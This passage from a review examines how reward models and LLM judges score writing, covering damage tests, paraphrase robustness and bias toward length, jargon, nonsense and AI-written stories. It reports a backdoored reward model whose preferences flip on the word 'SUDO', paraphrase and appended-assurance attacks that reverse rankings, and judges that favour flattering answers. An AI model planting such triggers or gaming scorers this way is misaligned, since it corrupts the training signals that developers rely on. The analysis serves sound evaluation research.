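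Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task. The tasks covered 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to speeches and product manuals. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses, those that had serious grammar mistakes or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not very different.

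The tests covered LLM judges, standard reward models and generative reward models, which are also trained to judge texts but write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Type of scorer | Number tested | Average accuracy over both languages | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
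| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that standard training mostly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. They also emphasise that generative reward models reached 81.8%, but this was one model's score on the English pairs. Another generative model of the same size scored only 56.8% on those pairs, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Among the LLM judges, those designed to reason did no better than the others.

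One of the four standard reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, which is far too many to be luck. Another was built to judge mathematics, so its poor result is weak evidence about reward models for writing. Its English results are also identical to those of a different model in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out both of these models raises the average for standard reward models only to 54.7%, so the main finding stands.

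The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that a single model's accuracy can vary by more than 40 points between genres. The lowest accuracy, 18.2%, is for Chinese poetry. Almost all the percentages for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 pairs and that the model with that score got two of them right.

The texts in each pair were also only loosely matched on length. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones, so many pairs can't have been close in length. A length bias could therefore raise or lower a scorer's results.

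The results would be easier to interpret with a human figure for comparison, like the 85.6% in the summary test. A reward model's score of 62.6% would be fairly good if a new reader agreed with the benchmark's labels only 70% of the time, but poor if the reader agreed 90% of the time.

### Later tests of LLM judges and reward models

Newer LLM judges also did poorly on these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The judges' average accuracy was 57.8%, and the best result was 63.9%. GPT-5.2 got 52.7% with a simple prompt and 57.2% when the prompt included scoring criteria. Stronger models released since then may do better.

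Some of these judges were very sensitive to the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in a pair, GPT-5.2 changed its choice 46.0% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 78.7% and Kimi-K2.6 only 10.6%. But order was not the main cause of the low accuracy. A judge that changes its choice after a swap is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% overall, so it must have been right on only about 55% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. The same calculation gives about 57% for Kimi-K2.6.

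*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of task, casts doubt on the advantage of generative reward models. A standard reward model, Skywork-V2-Qwen3, ranked 67.7% of its writing pairs correctly, while a generative one ranked 62.4% correctly. The paper suggests that the many differences in format and phrasing between long texts may distract generative models from the style they should be judging. The two benchmarks used different models and pairs, so neither settles which type is better for judging prose.

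*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the answer can also depend on how developers use the scorer. In its creative writing experiments, trained judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered at once. But when each kind of judge was used to train a writer model, the judges that answered at once gave better results. This comparison relied on a separate reward model trained on Reddit users' votes, so the reversal still needs confirmation from human readers.

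## Does the score fall for damage and stay put for harmless rewording?

Damaging a text is far easier than improving one. An improvement takes a skilled editor, and other readers then have to confirm it. A program can scramble a story, and no panel of readers is needed to confirm that the original was better. The score should drop after such damage but barely move when a tester changes only the wording or format.

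### Two requirements that can come apart

Take an invented news sentence and two altered versions of it:

- Original: "The council closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks."
- Damaged: "Inspectors closed the bridge after the council found cracks."
- Reworded: "Cracks turned up in an inspection, so the council shut the bridge."

The damaged version reports the wrong events, while the reworded one gives the same news. Three crude scoring rules would treat them as follows:

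| Scoring rule | Original | Damaged | Reworded | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every text 5 points | 5 | 5 | 5 | Ignores damage |
| Give 9 points to the exact original and 0 to anything else | 9 | 0 | 0 | Penalises harmless rewording |
| Give a point for each word of the original that reappears | 9 | 9 | 5 | Both |

A tester who tried only damage would approve the second rule, and one who tried only rewording would approve the first. The third rule resembles ROUGE, an older measure of summary quality that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues note that shuffling a summary's sentences hardly changes its ROUGE score.

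Researchers often call a score's fall after damage "sensitivity" and its stability under harmless rewording "robustness". Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) describe the two as complementary in *reWordBench*, and most studies test only one.

### Damaged summaries

Stiennon and colleagues built ten sets of summary pairs to test their two reward models. In each pair, one summary was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each model gave that summary the higher score, where chance is 50%. A "reference summary" is one written by the post's author.

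| Better text | Worse text | Smaller model (1.3 billion parameters) | Larger model (6.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
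| Three random sentences, in the post's order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

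The role reversals are the most impressive result, because the models must have responded to who did what to whom.

The results for shuffled sentences look much weaker, but the test's design may partly explain this. If the team shuffled at random, three sentences would end up in their original order one time in six, leaving the scorer with two identical texts to compare. Even a perfect scorer would then reach only about 92%, with ties split evenly.

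It is also unclear what the larger model's scores depended on. Shuffling three connected sentences should do more harm than shuffling three random ones, which don't follow from each other. Yet the larger model scored the unshuffled version higher about equally often in both cases. A reward model receives the post along with the summary, so the scores may have depended on whether the sentences followed the post's order instead of whether they made sense together.

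The larger model did not do better on every test. The smaller model preferred the summary with the pointless question about two times in three. Such a question belongs in many summaries of posts that ask for advice, so the model had probably learned it as a shortcut. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but did much worse on repeated titles, where it was right only 58.4% of the time.

Length may explain this result, since both models favoured edits that made a summary longer. The last three rows are consistent with this. The larger model preferred the reference summary to the first two sentences of the post 73.8% of the time, but to the first three only 56.4% of the time. It also scored three random sentences above the reference summary about 40% of the time, although human labelers in the same project gave poor ratings to summaries that copied sentences from the post. However, a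 third sentence also adds information, and the labels in this table reflect the team's intentions rather than blind readers' judgments. That hardly matters for a reversed summary, but it leaves some doubt about the last three rows.

### Stories in scrambled order

LLM judges need the same sort of check, and the result can depend on a single word in the prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, studied whether training makes LLM judges favour predictable writing. They first checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from nonsense. Without that check, a judge developing a bias would look the same as one only starting to understand the task.

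The tests covered seven versions of two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have about 7 billion parameters each and whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it learns to imitate example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO) it learns from preference pairs. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

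Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a text to complete instead of asking for a written verdict. The prompt showed two stories, labeled A and B, and ended just before naming the more creative one. The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "A" or "B", then swapped the stories and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

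The check used 60 very short stories, six for each of ten writing prompts. The researchers paired each story with a copy with its words shuffled, and a judge passed if it preferred the original in at least 80% of the pairs. They then repeated the check with "better" in place of "more creative".

| LLM judge | Chose the real story when asked which was "better" | Chose the real story when asked which was "more creative" |
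|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained version failed. Most of the trained versions tended to answer "A" in both orders, which put them near chance. Zephyr's SFT version instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so it was following the answer format.

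Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this judge treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text has any value. They checked other explanations on the two SFT judges. Putting the question in each model's usual chat format made little difference. A programming error had put "more better" in the second question, but with the grammar corrected, the two judges still chose the real story 95% and 97% of the time.

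The failure therefore depends on the combination of judge and question. It doesn't show that the judge chooses randomly between real stories. In one example, Zephyr's SFT judge sensibly preferred a complete story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. In another, it preferred a story that ended with a stray word count. These two were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge chose well.

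A judge can also be worse at detecting damage in some languages than in others. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers damaged in five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names and repeating sentences as padding. The judge preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English but only 66.0% in Swahili. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict in Swahili stayed the same for only 48% of pairs. The test used only ten original answers per language, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a judge that passes in English needs a separate check in other languages.

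### Vocabulary, structure and voice

Scrambling a text damages all its qualities at once, so a tester has to damage them separately to find out which ones affect the score. Moëll (2026) tried to do this in *What is Good?* with five famous passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Moëll rewrote each passage by hand in six ways, and an LLM judge, DeepSeek R1, scored every version out of 10. The table gives the average loss in score over five runs of DeepSeek R1, and the loss in a single run of another LLM judge, QwQ.

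| Damage | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace distinctive words with common ones | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Remove images and sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Break varied sentences into uniform short ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Rewrite in a neutral, generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simplify and fragment the sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

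Simpler vocabulary lowered scores the least with both judges, even though DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often included praise for precise word choice. Structural damage lowered DeepSeek R1's scores about seven times as much as simpler vocabulary did. An LLM judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of what its score depends on.

The averages don't show how much the effects varied between authors. A generic voice lowered the Woolf passage's score by 5.7 points but the Orwell passage's by only 0.4. Uniform short sentences lowered the Fitzgerald passage's score by 5.4 points and the Morrison passage's by 0.2. With only five passages, replacing one author could change the order of the table. Repeated runs show that DeepSeek R1's scores are fairly stable, but they don't add passages.

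The losses from different kinds of damage are also hard to compare. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" changes one word, while a rewrite in a neutral voice can change nearly every word, so its larger loss may just reflect a larger change. The edits to rhythm and structure also overlap, since both break up long sentences. In a related test, DeepSeek R1 named the author or work for four of five literary passages in its reasoning, so it may have kept giving high scores to famous text that it still recognised after the damage. There were no human scores for the damaged versions, so a loss of 0.41 points for plainer words could be too small or about right.

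Whether replacing words with synonyms should count as damage depends on the kind of writing. Moëll treated replacement with common synonyms as damage, because word choice is part of what makes literary prose good. Most tests of rewording treat such changes as harmless, which is reasonable for an answer to a factual question. A tester has to decide whether the change counts as damage before looking at the scores.

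### Rewording both texts in a pair

It is hard to change the form of a text without affecting its quality at all. Even adding quotation marks around an answer arguably makes its style a little worse. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by making the same change to both texts in a preference pair. Both scores may then fall, but the better text should still score higher.

They altered pairs from RewardBench, the general benchmark for reward models, in 28 ways, which fall into three groups:

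- Fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks on each side of a text, spaces around punctuation, or a meaningless phrase like "and true is true" repeated at the end.
- Changes that resemble everyday variation, such as paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typing errors or a missing word.
- Changes for particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a computer program or altering the format of a mathematical answer.

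The team tested seven standard reward models and three generative ones, all among the highest scorers on RewardBench. Every model lost accuracy, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The standard reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

In many cases accuracy fell below 50%, so the model scored the worse text higher more often than not. A scorer choosing at random would stay near 50%, so something in the altered pairs must have biased it toward the worse text. Some of the changes were designed to do this. One added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. The comments don't affect what the programs do, but they make false claims about quality, so adding them is hardly harmless rewording in the ordinary sense.

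Part of the reward models' success on RewardBench's mathematics pairs came from a formatting quirk that ordinary testing had missed. Every correct solution presented its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen to almost zero, so these models' scores did depend on the mathematics to some extent.

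Ordinary paraphrasing did less harm than the overall results suggest. The team trained a standard reward model of its own as a baseline (for an experiment in retraining on paraphrases) and reported its results for each part of the benchmark:

| Type of pair | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after all changes | Loss from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
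| Conversation with subtle differences | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Mathematics and programming | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

For ordinary conversation, paraphrasing caused a drop of 5 points, while the other changes caused an average drop of 15.9. The paraphrase figures are the most relevant to writing quality, since writers rarely make changes like surrounding their work with twenty quotation marks. Some of the paraphrase drop may come from flawed paraphrases rather than the reward model. Another language model wrote them, and the team checked only a small sample by hand, so some may have changed the meaning or made the better text worse.

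Measuring accuracy alone can also miss changes in the scores. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations barely affected the ranking but shifted the scores a great deal. Such shifts matter little for best-of-N selection between similarly worded texts, but they can affect reinforcement learning.

### Measuring a loss of confidence

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scores the better of two texts 3 points higher predicts that 95% of people will prefer that text. If rewording narrows the gap to 0.5, the prediction falls to 62%. The ranking is still right, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change, but the model has lost most of its ability to separate the two texts.

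*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss. For each pair, it subtracts the predicted percentage after a change from the percentage before it. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, luck is an unlikely explanation.

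They also report an effect size, the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes are normally distributed, an effect size of 0.45 means that confidence fell on about two pairs in three.

The researchers tested 26 models on chat questions from the RM-Bench benchmark. Most were standard reward models, but the set also included general language models used as judges and models whose preferences come from DPO training. Testing each model on ten changes gave 260 tests. At the 5% level, about 13 of these would be false positives even if no model had any weakness, so the method includes a stricter threshold to account for multiple tests.

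In the published results, confidence fell significantly for 22 of the 26 models under at least one change. (The paper's text gives the share as 80.7%, which would be 21 models.) Changes to the answers generally did more harm than changes to the question. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly affected 20 models and translating the answers affected 22, while adding spaces around the question's punctuation affected only three.

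These results suggest that many reward models rely too much on particular words. However, Zang and colleagues first describe synonyms and translation as changes that preserve meaning, but later write that both "alter the semantic core of the response". If the meaning did change, some loss of confidence would be justified. Translation also tests whether a model knows the other language, which is separate from how well it judges quality.

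The method also misses unwarranted rises in confidence, because it flags only falls. When the researchers expanded the answers or added headings and lists, the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, rose with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.49. The test counts these cases as passes, even though confidence should not have moved in either direction if those changes really left the relative quality of the answers unchanged.

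### Searching for a paraphrase that reverses the ranking

The studies so far chose their changes without looking at the scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a much harsher test, which rewords two texts to reverse the reward model's preference between them. A program finds the five places in each text where the words most influence the score, and GPT-4o rewrites those places with instructions to preserve the meaning. This repeats until the worse text scores higher, up to a limit of 15 rounds.

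The researchers tried this only on pairs that the reward model had already ranked correctly. The table shows results for 2,312 pairs of chatbot answers from a collection about avoiding harm. The last column combines the other two. For example, the first model's figure is 61.9% × (1 − 0.410) = 36.5%.

| Reward model | Ranked correctly at first | Share of those reversed by paraphrasing | Share of all pairs ranked correctly and not reversed |
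|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 24.8% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 51.2% |

Other researchers had deliberately trained the last model on some false labels so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed the model's preference in 92.5% of the pairs it had ranked correctly. Tests with ordinary paraphrases would not have found this fault.

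Leaving out the pairs that a model first got wrong makes sense because every reversal is then a new error, but the resulting figures can't be compared with the accuracy losses in reWordBench. Suppose a reward model ranks 62 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewording turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones. Its accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 62% to 60%, but 10 of its 62 correct rankings, or 16%, are reversed. Accuracy on all pairs can hide instability because corrections partly offset new errors, whereas the reversal rate leaves out the corrections.

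The reversal rates also describe a worst case, in which a program finds paraphrases that reverse the ranking. A writer who rephrased an answer would not necessarily reverse the ranking 41% of the time. The worst case still matters for a scorer used in reinforcement learning.

Not all of the paraphrases were harmless. In one published example, the better answer gently suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress. The paraphrase begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". The advice is much the same, but some readers would find the new tone flippant and might rank the answer lower themselves.

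The same study added a sentence to each text instead of rewording it. The better answer got a warning, such as a statement that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one got an assurance that it was helpful and safe. This reversed between 26.6% and 76.0% of the correct rankings, depending on the model. A model that scores a text as if these false sentences were true is responding to more than style, so this weakness is different from sensitivity to paraphrase.

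### What gross damage can show

No competent reader would prefer a story with its words scrambled to the original. A scorer that does so repeatedly can't be trusted to judge text quality, and there is little point in measuring its finer preferences until developers fix the fault. The practical harm depends on how they use the score. In best-of-N selection, the fault may never show, since a good writer model rarely produces scrambled text. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can make rare but high-scoring texts common.

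Passing is much weaker evidence, because in practice a scorer mostly compares two decent texts. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the original summary to the role-reversed one 97.4% of the time. When it compared two summaries by the same writer model, it agreed with a labeler on about 70% of pairs, or 62% if the writer model had been trained on human feedback. Labelers agreed with each other about as often (71% and 60%), so the reward model did roughly as well as a person. Still, nobody could have predicted the reward model's agreement rates from its result on role-reversed summaries.

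Subtler damage is harder to produce deliberately. KC acknowledges that the five kinds of damage in BabelJudge leave out style shifts, mild factual errors and fluent fabrications. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to build pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability.

Their other two checks show how much the choice of damage matters. When they paired each story with its own first sentence, every judge preferred the full story at least 95% of the time, but a program that only counted words would have scored 100%. When they paired each story with an intact one written for a different prompt, the judges chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was "better". The same judges had recognised scrambled text at least 88% of the time.

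## Does the model reward padding, ornament and literary-sounding nonsense?

In a manipulation test, a higher score is a mistake only if the added material is worthless. A longer answer may explain more, and a metaphor may improve a story, so testers need to know how readers respond to the same change.

### Nonsense that GPT models rated highly

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models respond to ornament when they act as judges. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes his experiments. He asked the models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, starting with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir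 and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times.

The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig found that models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. E-rater had also given nonsense essays high scores, but a GPT model, unlike e-rater, can usually explain what a sentence means.

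The news report gives no average scores and mentions no human ratings, which makes the result hard to interpret. Some readers might also rate a strange but vivid fragment above the very flat starting text for literary quality. Another of Heilig's findings is less open to this objection. When he added nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower. Nonsense makes an argument harder to follow, so it could justify a lower rating but not a higher one.

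Preference training may have taught the models to favor impressive wording, if the people who compared answers liked it. The models could also have learned from ordinary text that such wording is common in admired literature. To separate these explanations, a tester would need copies of a model from before and after preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested small open models of this kind with scrambled stories, and those models had begun to fail before any preference training.

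Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT labelling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, those phrases no longer measure the weakness, and testers would need new ones.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that nonsense can disrupt an AI's judgment but doubted that people are "so very different". A tester could check this by giving the same texts to readers who don't know where they came from. If the readers also preferred the nonsense, the models would be reproducing a human weakness. The weakness would still matter wherever nobody checks the ratings. Shevlin gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

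### Trained reward models compared with human readers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares how automated scorers and people judge five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user's opinions, and vagueness. The scorers were three LLM judges and four reward models trained on the same collection of preference pairs.

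For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, one per question, to increase the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to reduce the feature, and the scorers compared the two rewritten versions. Because GPT-4o had written both versions, the general polish it adds was less likely to affect the comparison. Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human preference.

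The table shows the reward models' results for three of the features, excluding pairs without a clear human majority. The last column is derived from the team's published agreement rates.

| Feature increased | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer | Pairs on which all three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | 89.5% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
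| Technical jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |

The reward models' figures are misleading without the human ones. The models chose the answer with more jargon less than half the time, but that was still more often than people, who chose it only about a fifth of the time. The models chose lists nine times in ten, and so did people. (The published prompt for removing lists repeats the one for removing flattery, probably because of a copying error.) After the team retrained the reward models to disfavour lists, the models disagreed with people on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%, although a rise that small could be due to chance.

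The reward models also failed to distinguish useful from useless jargon. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. If they had picked the jargon-filled answer at random in 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed on about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.485).

When GPT-4o added jargon to answers without adding expertise, most people disliked it, but the models still often rewarded it. Their training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Jargon probably tends to accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so the models may have learned to use it as a shortcut for judging expertise.

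The length result needs more caution. All three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, so a reward model that disagreed with the majority on a particular pair was not clearly wrong. The longer answers may also have contained more information, so some people may have preferred them for good reason. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and mentions stress hormones. The overall gap of 26 points is still too large to be due to chance.

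The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human judgments on more than half the pairs. But the researchers made those judgments themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew what the test was for, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

The flattery test shows why testers should compare individual pairs as well as overall rates. Its questions expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The reward models' overall rate therefore showed no bias towards flattery, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The LLM judges were clearly biased, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

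### Opposite changes that both raise the score

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges and several other scorers on seven data sets of more practical writing (peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions). Each scorer compared a text with a reference text for the same task, such as another review of the same paper.

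The LLM judges usually agreed with human ratings more closely than the other scorers did. On the four data sets with human ratings, the judges' rank correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The team then manipulated the texts in six ways. They added the same filler sentences to every text, or had a language model rephrase the texts, make their opinions more positive or more negative, hedge their claims, or exaggerate them. None of these changes was supposed to add information, so a judge failed a test if the average score it gave rose significantly. Not every change suited every data set, which left 30 tests per judge. Each judge failed between 18 and 26 of them.

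The next table gives results for one set of classroom peer reviews. The last four columns show how much the average score rose, in standard deviations of the scores.

| LLM judge | Correlation with human ratings | Rephrased | Claims hedged | Claims exaggerated | Filler added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
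| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Agreement with human ratings poorly predicted how much rephrasing a text would raise the score a model gave it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human ratings slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but rephrasing raised its scores almost four times as much.

Hedging, exaggeration and rephrasing that left the opinions unchanged all raised scores by similar amounts, even though hedging and exaggeration are opposite changes. The most likely explanation is that the judges were responding to the language model's rewriting, not to the strength of the claims. The pattern was the same in the other data sets. Across all four judges, hedging raised the average score in all 20 tests, exaggeration in 19 of 20 and rephrasing in 22 of 28. Empty filler raised it in only 7 of 28, all with peer reviews.

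These judges therefore mostly did not reward plain padding, but they gave higher scores to machine-polished text. This may not be a mistake, because the rephrasing prompt allowed the language model to reorganise a review, and a better-organised review can be more useful to its reader. Xu and colleagues treated polish as irrelevant because they wanted scores to reflect only information. They did not ask people to rate the rewritten texts, so their study doesn't show whether readers also found them better.

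The same doubt affects one of their six degradation tests. The LLM judges' scores usually fell when the team deleted every other sentence, reversed a review's verdict or substituted a text about something else. But scores often rose when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a replacement from limited information, such as the question alone or the opening of a news article. The average score given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 0.28 standard deviations for news summaries and by 1.18 for answers to medical questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges reward plausible but superficial text. That is reasonable for the summaries, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the opening of each article. For the medical questions, it may have been able to write a better answer than the original from the question alone.

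The team also developed a scorer that passed all 30 manipulation tests. It divides the reference text into separate claims and uses a language model to find the share that the rated text supports. It then subtracts the share the text supports in references from unrelated tasks. A review that supports 7 of the 10 claims in its own reference and 1 of the 10 in an unrelated one scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Adding empty filler doesn't change the score, because filler supports no claims. Generic statements tend to support claims in both references, so they largely cancel out.

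The trade-off for this resistance is that the new scorer agreed with human ratings less well than the best LLM judge did on all four data sets. On the reviews in the table, its correlation with human ratings was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the judge. It also ignores style by design, so it can't judge how well a story is written.

### Checking a suspected bias in both directions

A tester who chooses the features in advance can find only biases that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest new ones. This "explainer" reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes what the reward model may have rewarded.

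Suppose the system generates the hypothesis that the reward model favours answers that end with an offer of further help. The system adds such an offer to the lower-scored answer, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, whose score should fall. The hypothesis passes only if both happen. Requiring both guards against the problem in Xu and colleagues' results. If any machine rewriting raised the score, adding the offer would seem to confirm the hypothesis, but removing it would also raise the score, so the hypothesis would fail.

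He et al. trained their explainers to prefer passing suggestions over failing ones, then tested them on three reward models. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed, depending on the reward model. For the best of the trained explainers, 41% to 48% passed. More than half still failed, so a plausible explanation of a score is weak evidence until someone has edited the texts to check it.

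A suggestion can pass and still not describe a bias. If a reward model favoured correct arithmetic, adding correct arithmetic would raise the score and removing it would lower the score. The team therefore selected features that seemed unrelated to an answer's real quality. This selection can go wrong without human readers. Someone might reasonably have counted list formatting as a bias, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people liked lists as often as the reward models did.

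### AI stories and human stories

An LLM judge may also favour the general style of language models, rather than any single feature that a tester could add or remove. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 stories by five language models. People and an LLM judge rated the stories out of 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them.

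The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities. People did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration (how detailed a story is). The table shows five of the 11:

| Quality | People's average: human stories | People's average: AI stories | LLM judge's average: human stories | LLM judge's average: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
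| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI stories, but their evidence is uneven. People also gave the AI stories higher average scores on every quality except surprise, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On creativity, people scored the AI stories 0.11 points higher and the judge scored them 0.10 higher. Only the judge's difference was statistically significant, because its scores varied so little. Novelty is better evidence of bias, since the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher and people only 0.15.

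The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so it would be useless for choosing the most creative of several AI drafts. It was not much better at ranking the human stories, where the rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

The judge also seems to have scored creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise, while people's creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. Training a writer model on this judge's scores might therefore encourage extra detail, whether or not it made the stories more interesting.

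However, a preference for AI stories is not always a bias, because an LLM judge with that preference may be agreeing with many readers. n-tv's *Kurzgeschichten von ChatGPT finden viele Menschen fesselnder* (2026) reports that many people found ChatGPT's short stories more gripping than stories by human writers. Any comparison of the judge's preferences with readers' preferences has to hide authorship from both, because what people and language models know about a text's author can influence their judgments. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this bias in judgments of literary style.

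### When length and ornament are part of quality

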